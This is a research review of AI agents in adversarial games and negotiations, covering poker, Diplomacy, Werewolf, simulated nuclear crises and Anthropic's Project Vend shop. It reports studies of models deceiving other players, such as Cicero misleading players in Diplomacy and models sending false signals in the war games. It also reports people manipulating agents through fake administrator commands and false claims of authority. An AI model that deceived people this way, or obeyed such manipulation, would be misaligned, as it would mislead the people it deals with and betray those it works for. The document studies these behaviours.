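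Thousands of teams tried to beat the program and almost all of them failed, which is a good result against human opposition, but some won even though they had only four days to study it. OpenAI had seen this before with a one-on-one bot that beat top professionals in 2017. When the company let people play more than a thousand games against that bot using any tactics they liked, they found several tricks that worked, such as luring away the computer-controlled soldiers that normally march down the map. A 99.4% win rate would be excellent for a product, but if a system is guarding something valuable, the one team that can beat it ten times in a row matters more.

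### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so the guarantee applies, and programs have a better record there. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists over 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, while a good professional wins about 5 against ordinary opponents.

The professionals had money at stake and compared notes every evening on where Libratus seemed weak. Libratus had calculated its basic strategy with CFR on a simplified game that allowed only certain bet sizes, so the players could look for weaknesses by betting amounts in between. Each night, Libratus calculated proper responses to the unfamiliar bets they had used most, which narrowed those gaps by the next day. It also recalculated the later part of each hand in more detail during play. *PokerSkill*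 (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that all this took more than 15 million hours of processor time.

Libratus is one of the clearest counterexamples to the strong version of the limit in a game with opponents. Its opponents were skilled and motivated and had time to learn its habits, but they still lost. However, the win depended on the game having fixed rules and exactly two players, and on nightly repairs that KataGo never had.

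Pluribus (2019) also used CFR and self-play, but at a table of six, where there is no theoretical guarantee that they work. Its basic strategy took only about 12,400 hours of processor time to compute. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, each against five professionals from a group of 13. The standard error was about 2.5, so the margin was less certain than Libratus's. The result suggests that a method won't necessarily fail because it lacks a guarantee, though poker may be a favorable case, since the rules forbid players to team up and most hands soon come down to two people.

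As in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play gives up winnings from weak opponents, but going after those winnings makes a player exploitable. Li and Huang (2026) limit this risk in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Their program looks for an opponent's habits that it can confirm statistically and computes a strategy to exploit them. Before playing that strategy, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it and rejects the strategy if the amount is over a fixed budget.

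In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, their program gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for proof that exploiting the opponent was paying off. It stayed within its budget in all 36,000 hands audited across three games. A simpler program that used the same model of the opponent but just mixed equilibrium play with exploitation exceeded the budget 13.6 times over in Leduc. The method would suit a negotiator well, but it requires calculating the worst case exactly, which so far is possible only in small games.

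### Teaching language models through self-play

AlphaStar and Libratus could each play only one game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose language models by self-play and tested whether this improved their performance on other tasks. The models played noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward came from the result of the game.

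The two seats in a game are often unequal. In noughts and crosses, for example, moving first is an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each seat in each game, and strengthens or weakens behaviour according to how far the result was above or below that average. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

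After 400 training steps, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had seen no such problems during training. Training on the three-card poker game alone raised the score to 43.4%, while training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to habits such as working through cases one at a time, which appeared in 72% of the late game transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions.

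Self-play also helped more than practice against a fixed opponent. One model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but gained less on the reasoning tests. It seems to have learned that opponent's habits, as a negotiator might learn to beat one simulated supplier.

The gains were much smaller for models that had already received other training. A model trained on reasoning tasks with a verifier improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. In games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, including three that weren't part of the training, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, compared with 18.7% for the untrained base model. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without self-play. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from skills that a base model would pick up from almost any sensible training, such as following the rules and answering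 in the right format.

*SPIRAL* mostly shows that practice against opponents can help models with checkable problems. The proposed limit is about the reverse, whether models trained on checkable problems can handle opponents, and watching those models play is a more useful way to find out.

### Language models at the poker table

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools or special training, and the scoring method removed most of the effect of luck in the cards. *PokerSkill* later used the same opponent to test models that had access to a library of advice written by expert human players. A simple program selected the advice for each situation, and the model then chose its action.

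| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 |
| A player who folds whenever checking isn't possible | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with *PokerSkill* | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with *PokerSkill* | 5.7 |

GPT-4 would have done better by folding every hand it could. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3 lost slightly less than a specialised program that had won the annual computer championship, though the difference is within the margin of error. As a rough human comparison, the four professionals lost 14.7 to Libratus. Provost and colleagues don't report that anyone trained these models for poker, so the trend looks like general skill carrying over to a game with hidden information and an opponent, which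 counts against the strong version of the limit.

GPT-5.3 still misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours but reasoned as though it had a king and a queen. Li and colleagues also argue that the models know the right principles but often apply the wrong one when playing, which would explain why a reminder of the relevant advice cut their losses by 49–61%. That advice came from people who had spent years studying poker, so the improved scores partly reflect human expertise.

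All these scores measure average performance. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent, so it gains from bad moves but not from predictable ones. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably very exploitable. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent would know to fold. Someone who had played a few hundred hands against GPT-5.3 could probably win much more than GTO Wizard AI did.

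Tournaments among language models have the same limitation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a two-player poker tournament for eight leading models on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* put 17 models at a ten-seat table for 20,000 hands and let them use what they had seen of each other's play. Such contests can show which model wins the most from the others, but the winner, like Anna in the rock-paper-scissors league, may simply have met opponents who didn't know how to beat it.

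### Opponents that look for patterns

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with 411 people at repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Some bots adapted by searching the opponent's past moves for a pattern, predicting the next move and playing the one that beat it. Others followed a fixed habit 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move.

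Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. They also identified the simpler bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually caught up. The two hardest adaptive bots found patterns in how people play and pushed the human win rate below one in three, the rate expected from choosing at random. These bots also exploited GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, but could not exploit the other three models.

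To see what might explain the difference, Wang and colleagues had an AI system write short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for predicting humans counted only how often the opponent played each move. The one for Gemini also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept a more detailed record still. These programs are guesses about behaviour and may not match what happens inside a person or a model.

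This is good evidence that language models can cope with an opponent that adapts, and progress has been quick. In a similar test published by other researchers in 2024, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. But the three strong models won only slightly more than a third of their rounds against the hardest adaptive bots. Those bots always played the counter to the move they predicted, so a player who worked out their method could have beaten them heavily. The models avoided being exploited but did little to exploit the bots. They also faced bots designed in advance, which is a much easier test than an adversary trained specifically against them.

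Smaller models do much worse when researchers look at each decision separately. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games of hidden information, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. At every decision they asked the model for its move, and then separately what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or dice. The games were small enough to calculate what a player should believe if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.

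On average, a model would have had to move 25–29% of its probability to match the correct belief. For example, a model that puts the chance of a king at 45% when it should be 70% is off by 25 points. A player who kept to the starting odds and ignored everything that happened in the game would have been closer. The models also didn't reliably act on their stated beliefs. They chose the best move given those beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% for random play.

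In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium player varied its moves, the model's move never depended on the situation. The settings explain some of this, since such rigid play was less common when the models chose their words with a little randomness. Kingston and colleagues also didn't test large models or models trained to reason at length, so their results are a warning about cheap agents but provide little evidence about the best ones. Still, the gap between belief and action looks very much like what happened in poker.

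*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 944 agents of many kinds, from 76 teams, played 29,571 games of four types. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. The other games were a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, a deception game similar to Werewolf.

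In the division open to models of any size, a model with only 8 billion parameters placed first across the first three games. Its team had trained it by reinforcement learning against a changing set of opponents, and it finished ahead of a prompted GPT-5. Its lead over second place was small, at 38.0 points to 37.1. In Colonel Blotto, a network with 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many, won 78.4% of its games. This network was not a language model, although language models had helped to train it.

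At games with a clear winner, practice against opponents can make up for a large difference in general ability. When one team gave its agent a memory and a module for making deductions, the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%, but it rose to 45% after the team trained the agent to use them. The rankings are somewhat unreliable because many agents broke the rules. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because of an illegal clue, so some agents won points through their opponents' errors. The results for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma are more reliable, since errors occurred in 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games and in none of the prisoner's dilemma games.

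### Writing the solver instead of playing the game

The poker tests didn't allow tools, but a working agent usually has them and could write a specialised program to play for it. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, each model has five rounds to write and improve a poker bot, and the bots then play each other at tables of six. One MINDGAMES team took a similar approach, having a small model write code to work out its moves, and came second in its division without any training.

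Models can also improve the methods themselves. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the code of a CFR algorithm and asked it to reduce exploitability. A program scored each new version on four small games and kept the promising ones for further changes. They then tested the best version, VAD-CFR, on 14 more games. Compared with several algorithms designed by human experts, it ranked in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 15. One of its most useful ideas was to leave the first 500 rounds out of the average, so that poor early play doesn't spoil the final strategy.

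This worked because a computer can calculate exploitability exactly in small games. Exploitability measures how well a strategy would hold up against its worst possible opponent, and a program could return that number after each attempt. Researchers had therefore turned a problem about opponents into an ordinary coding task with a verifier. An agent that is good only at code can sometimes solve adversarial problems this way, which is a serious objection to inferring AI weakness directly from adversarial settings.

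In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues tried to evolve search methods that would work for any game. The new methods did better than most standard ones across more than 400 games. They were also less exploitable in small card and dice games, although nobody had selected them for that. But specialised programs for games such as chess and Go beat them almost every time at medium and high difficulty, because good search could not replace knowledge of which positions are strong.

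The system in these experiments also evolved a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. This result is directly relevant to dealing with people, because a player who draws conclusions from behaviour can be misled by deliberate deception. The same component might well help against ordinary opponents, who aren't trying to deceive it in the worst possible way.

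In poker, an agent that can write and run a solver doesn't need to be a good player. Human professionals also learn from solvers, though they can't use one at the table. But a solver only works on a game that somebody has specified, including the players, their possible moves and what each player wants. In a supply negotiation, the agent would have to specify all of this using its own judgement, and the supplier could make the model wrong by bringing in a rival buyer or proposing a clause that nobody had thought of. Even in poker, where the rules never changed, professionals found bets that Libratus's simplified game had left out, and a supercomputer had to work overnight to fill the gaps.

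## Lying opponents in Diplomacy and Werewolf

In the board game Diplomacy, players can tell each other anything and often lie, whereas poker players can mislead opponents only through bets. Diplomacy still has exact rules and a definite winner, which puts it somewhere between poker and a real negotiation. In 2022 Meta built an agent that beat most of the people it played, but later studies suggest that it won mainly through skill at moving its pieces rather than skill at negotiating.

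### Why Diplomacy players need each other

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can sustain one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Before every move, the players talk in private, two at a time, and then all seven submit their orders at once. They can promise anything during the talks, but the promises are not binding.

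In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, so an army that attacks an occupied province alone will fail. It succeeds if a neighbouring unit supports it, and that unit can belong to another player. Suppose France promises to support a German attack on Belgium, which England holds. If France keeps its word, Germany takes Belgium. But France could instead march into Munich, which Germany left empty because it trusted France.

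Self-play does not guarantee good play in a game like this, as with the two drivers on the narrow road. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes an agent, DORA, that learned a version of Diplomacy without messages purely by playing itself. It became superhuman in the two-player version. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human play lost by a wide margin against six copies of DORA. But a single DORA among six human-like agents did no better than average, because it had learned conventions that only its own copies followed.

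Meta's researchers dealt with this by keeping self-play close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that loses reward in training when it strays too far from what people would do. In a 200-game tournament with human players, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than anyone else who played more than two games. The agent also developed strategies of its own. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets.

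### How Cicero planned and talked

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, added conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), trained a language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. The language model didn't decide what to do. A separate planning module chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. A turn went like this:

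1. Cicero predicted what each of the other players would do, given the board and its conversation with that player.
2. It chose the move that did best against those predictions.
3. For each player it was talking to, it looked at the moves that player was reasonably likely to make and picked the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model wrote a message that matched both moves, its own and the one it wanted from the other player.
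5. Filters threw out bad messages.
6. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

The first step was also Cicero's defence against liars. Cicero assumed that each player wants a good result but also tends to behave as people usually do after such a conversation. In slightly simplified notation, the player maximises:

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

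Here π is the player's strategy and u(π) is its average payoff. τ is the prediction of a model that only imitates people, D measures how far π departs from that prediction, and λ sets how much the departure matters. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best π gives each move a probability proportional to τ(move) × exp(u(move)/λ).

Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and players keep such promises 80% of the time. If breaking the promise would raise England's expected score by 0.1, and λ is also 0.1, Cicero puts the chance of betrayal at about 40% instead of 20%. If England would gain 0.2, the chance rises to about 65%. Cicero only has to work out how much the sender would gain by breaking the promise, not whether the message is a lie.

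In one test position Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% confidence that the English fleet would leave, and pulled back its own forces. When England also asked France to empty two territories, Cicero withdrew its fleet but left its armies in place to guard the coast.

Sixteen classifiers screened Cicero's messages for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that didn't fit Cicero's plan, and a third removed those that would hurt its prospects, for example by warning a victim about an attack.

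Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league, with five minutes for each round of talks. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed they were talking to a machine.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Zijlstra agrees in *AI Finds A Way* that it generally didn't lie about what it was doing, and thinks this was good strategy. Peter Park and colleagues dispute that Cicero was largely honest in *AI Deception* (2023). In one example, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there.

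Cicero's design explains how it could mislead other players. It tied its messages to the moves it planned for the current turn, but what it said about later turns came from a model that imitated people, and people lie in Diplomacy. It could also make a promise sincerely, change its plan a minute later and not mention the change, because one of its filters was meant to keep damaging information from leaking. Cicero was therefore honest only in a narrow sense, and players could not safely rely on what it said about the following year.

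*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the Diplomacy agent Cicero broke its word. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that some opponents were machines, played against copies of Cicero. All players recorded their intended moves before the talks began. Software then compared these plans with the messages and the final orders. Persuasion counted as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move they had not already planned.

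| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than people did. The comparison is rough, because about half of the cases that the software flagged were false alarms, and it could detect only broken promises about particular moves, not broken alliances. Players nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

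### Tactics or talk

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Comparing its results with those of people playing the same country is a better measure of its strength. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, while people finished with 1.0. As Italy, which needs more careful coordination, it was only slightly ahead, at 4.1 to 3.9.

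To find out how much talking contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero and let only three of the seven send messages. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of the same planner may have little useful information to exchange, so this result doesn't prove that talk was useless against people. The persuasion rates are more convincing evidence, because Cicero was about half as persuasive as a human and still won most of the time.

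Talk does appear to matter in games between people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that players who discussed possible moves tended to gain more supply centres in the same year (a modest correlation of 0.24). Winners also used negotiating tactics more often than losers did. These correlations may not be causal, since players who write a lot may also be more committed to the game.

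Cicero is good evidence that an agent can beat people who lie to it, but much weaker evidence that it can negotiate better than they can, because most of its advantage came from planning moves on the board, where it could practise millions of them and score the results.

### General-purpose models at the board

Cicero could play only Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that ordinary language models could play the full game without special training. They described the board in text, listed the legal orders and had each model play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model. The score combined how long the model survived, how many supply centres it held and how early it won. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the small Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4.

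The models still made basic mistakes. The game software rejected 6–14% of their orders as invalid, and many units stood idle. A more aggressive prompt, which told the models that holding still never wins, cut Mistral-Small's share of idle orders from 58.9% to 24.1% and raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three in ten games to nine. Since changing the prompt can improve play this much, low scores in such tests are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

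Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, but the count includes failures to act. The models broke promises of support most often, between 66% and 76% of the time. Support orders are also among those that models most often get wrong, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes.

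Friendly relations may have lowered o3's score. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages, but with messages the gap was only 0.65 points and not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. Their tests had no human players, and the tested models played only the easiest country, so the results don't show how a current model would do in a seven-player game against experienced people.

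### Werewolf

Werewolf has no board, so an agent can't make up for poor talk with good tactics. Foaster, which runs a Werewolf contest for language models, uses a version with six players. Two are secretly wolves, and each knows who the other is. Every night the wolves choose a villager to kill, and every day the surviving players debate and vote to eliminate someone. One villager, the Seer, learns another player's role each night. Another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game. The villagers win if they eliminate both wolves.

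Foaster rates each model separately as a wolf and as a villager, because the wolves have to lie and the villagers have to work out who is lying. Both ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. GPT-5 was rated 1508 as a wolf. The next best, a fast version of Grok 4, was rated 1242, and most of the others were between 1100 and 1175.

As a wolf, GPT-5 usually ran for mayor, an office that decides tied votes, by promising fair and orderly debates. In one game it then accused the Seer, who was keeping quiet for safety, of failing to take a clear position, and the village voted the Seer out. Weaker models gave themselves away as wolves, as when Kimi-K2 asked why the wolves had attacked Alice, although nobody had announced the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake, and the villagers, played by GPT-5, noticed immediately.

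Villagers were good at catching contradictions like these but much worse at resisting a confident lie. In one game the real Seer, played by GPT-OSS 120B, correctly named Grok 4 as a wolf. Grok 4 replied that it was the Seer and its accuser was the wolf, and the remaining villager believed Grok 4.

It is hard to tell whether models are better at deceiving or at detecting deception. A wolf rating compares a model with other wolves, not with its own performance as a villager, and a game's rules may favour one side. The most direct comparison is *Among Us* (2025), by Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which tested 18 models in a similar game with hidden killers. It found that models trained by reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

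Google's Kaggle platform added Werewolf to its Game Arena in February 2026 and also tests models in both roles. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places and could spot players whose votes contradicted their public claims. But in both contests, models play only other models. DORA looked excellent when it played among copies of itself but was mediocre alongside other agents, and a lie that fools GPT-OSS might not fool friends who have played Werewolf together for years.

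### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 war games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

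Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low. In the middle of the escalation range, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust, and Claude won all six of its no-deadline games against other models. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games because it was so restrained. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, sometimes by escalating suddenly near the end. Just before GPT-5.2 attacked it with nuclear weapons, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down.

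Payne calls much of this deception, but the rules make it hard to tell whether it was. Each side saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal couldn't mislead anyone about the move it accompanied and could only affect the sender's reputation later. In one of GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprises, its signal matched the nuclear strike it had chosen, and an accident turned the strike into all-out war. Gemini's failure to foresee the change in behaviour is a weakness, but GPT-5.2 may not have planned to trap it.

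At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The models may have been playing to win, since the game gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives another reason to interpret these results cautiously. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

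No people played in Payne's crises. He cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Games between models can show how two AI advisers might provoke each other, or that a seemingly cautious model may stop being so when a deadline approaches. They can't show whether a model could outwit a human leader, who might be afraid, take a week to decide or telephone the other side.

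### When the agent is the target

Deceiving other models seems to need no special training. GPT-5 controlled whole games as a wolf, though nobody reports training it for Werewolf. General skill seems to have carried over to a game with opponents, as in poker, which counts against the strong version of the limit.

Resisting deception looks harder, at least for small models. Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over in one round of talks. Mistral-Small, which played all the other countries, improved its attitude to Turkey 11% of the time in response to lies, and rarely in response to appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time. This weakness matters even more for agents deployed in business.

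Cicero was much harder to manipulate. People changed its plans in only 8.6% of their attempts, even though they lied more often to Cicero (in about 5% of their messages) than to each other (2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues think the players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. That expectation was reasonable, since Cicero didn't consider how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Cicero still did well because it checked whether each player would gain from breaking a promise.

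That check depends on knowing what the other side wants. In Diplomacy, all players want supply centres and can see the whole board, but the buyer in a supply negotiation cannot see what its supplier would gain by breaking a promise.

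## Agents that bargain and run shops

When people bargain over a price, each side hides the worst offer it would accept, so nobody can tell from the deal alone whether it was a good one. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning the limits themselves in simulated negotiations, where language models do roughly as well as people. Customers found it much easier to take advantage of a language model that ran a real shop.

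### What a closed deal shows

Suppose a woman selling a used bicycle would accept $60 or more, and a man would pay up to $100 for it. They settle on $70. Both are pleased, because she got $10 more than her minimum and he paid $30 less than his maximum. But neither knows the other's limit, and she may never find out that he would have paid $95.

The limits are $40 apart. Economists call this gap the surplus, the total gain the two sides can divide. The seller got a quarter of it and the buyer got the rest.

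An outsider who sees only the price can't work this out, because the same price would have split the surplus evenly if her minimum had been $69 and his maximum $71. A failed negotiation is just as hard to judge. They missed a worthwhile deal if their limits were $60 and $100, but they were right not to agree if she needed $100 and he had only $60.

In a simulation the researchers choose both limits, so a program can score the result. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures whether each side avoided a deal that would lose it money, how much of the surplus each side got, and how often the two sides reached a deal. The bicycle seller would be scored as having avoided a loss and gotten 25% of the surplus.

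Even that 25% is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how the buyer would have reacted to a higher price. If he was about to walk away, $70 may have been the most she could get, and nobody can replay a real negotiation to find out.

An imperfect score is still enough to train on. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a seller who deals with several buyers at once and can't haggle at length with all of them. The seller has to find the buyer who would pay most, push that buyer's price up and never sell below cost. General-purpose models did not do this reliably, a weakness that training against a verifier might correct. But the buyers would still be simulated, as in the supply contract example.

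### How models bargain with each other

*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (Newsroom America, December 5, 2026) reported that Yale researchers had compared five leading models, but Yale's announcement didn't name the models or the winner. The underlying study is probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which also has five models and 15,000 negotiations. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model. The models made offers and sent messages through software commands, so a program could score every negotiation. The study also broke the scores down by the value of the item, since a model that negotiates well over a lamp might do badly over a car.

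Counting deals alone can make agents look much better than they are. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, and before accounting for delay, their deals captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the surplus. In the bicycle example, if each further round destroyed a tenth of what was left, a deal in the third round would leave $32.40 of the original $40.

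More capable models didn't reliably get more of the surplus. Which company made a model was a better predictor of whether it would gain or lose than its capability rank, which suggests that bargaining depends partly on tendencies that general ability doesn't remove. An agent's instructions about how patient to be mattered most.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied where agents go wrong in negotiations over several issues. Agents that were given information about the other side's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. Suppose a buyer knows that a supplier cares most about the delivery date. A good negotiator would concede the date in exchange for a lower price, but these agents often made such concessions without getting anything they valued highly in return. The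 final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Making the agents state what they wanted for each concession made individual moves look better, but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

The small models in the card games showed a similar gap between belief and action. A planning module like Cicero's might close that gap if someone could specify the possible trades and the value of each.

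### Friendly and forceful agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition at MIT to find out which instructions make an agent negotiate well. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations over a table, a chair, a lease and a job contract. GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and attention to the agent's own interests).

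MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. In successful negotiations alone, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. For example, a hypothetical agent that closes nine deals out of ten at 10 points each earns 90 points, while one that closes six at 13 points each earns 78. Dominant agents got more of the value when they reached a deal, but they deadlocked more often.

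The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better instructions. The agents also met as strangers with no memory of earlier negotiations. A supplier who deals with the same warm agent every month might learn how much the agent will concede to avoid a deadlock.

### Agents compared with people

*PieArena* (2026) compares more than 25,000 negotiations by agents with 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. According to its title, the best agents perform at the level of MBA students, while a brief announcement, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, states that they outperform trained MBA students. The negotiations had explicit constraints and fixed payoffs, so a program could score them exactly.

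In a Google DeepMind study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading language models played the same bargaining games. The two groups gained about the same surplus, though the models traded more conservatively. Specialised statistical programs beat both groups by making aggressive offers, which other players often rejected.

Still, these results count against the strong version of the limit, since the models seem to perform at roughly human level on a task with opponents and hidden information. But like the poker scores, these results measure average performance rather than exploitability.

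### Project Vend

A real customer can claim to be the agent's boss, while a simulated buyer can only accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how an agent handles real customers by having one run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It worked with Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company that had already tested models on a simulated vending business.

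Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the company's messaging system. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make profits by selling popular products bought from wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount, given that 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's value fell most after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

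Some failures didn't involve manipulation. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't have hired Claudius.

In *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic describes several changes it made at once for the second phase. It replaced Claudius's model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting a price, a requirement Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes.

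| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 |
| **Pricing** | Often quoted prices without research | Had to research the price first |
| **Financial result** | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the later part of the trial |
| **Typical successful trick** | Asking for a discount or a free item | Claiming authority or proposing an unusual contract |

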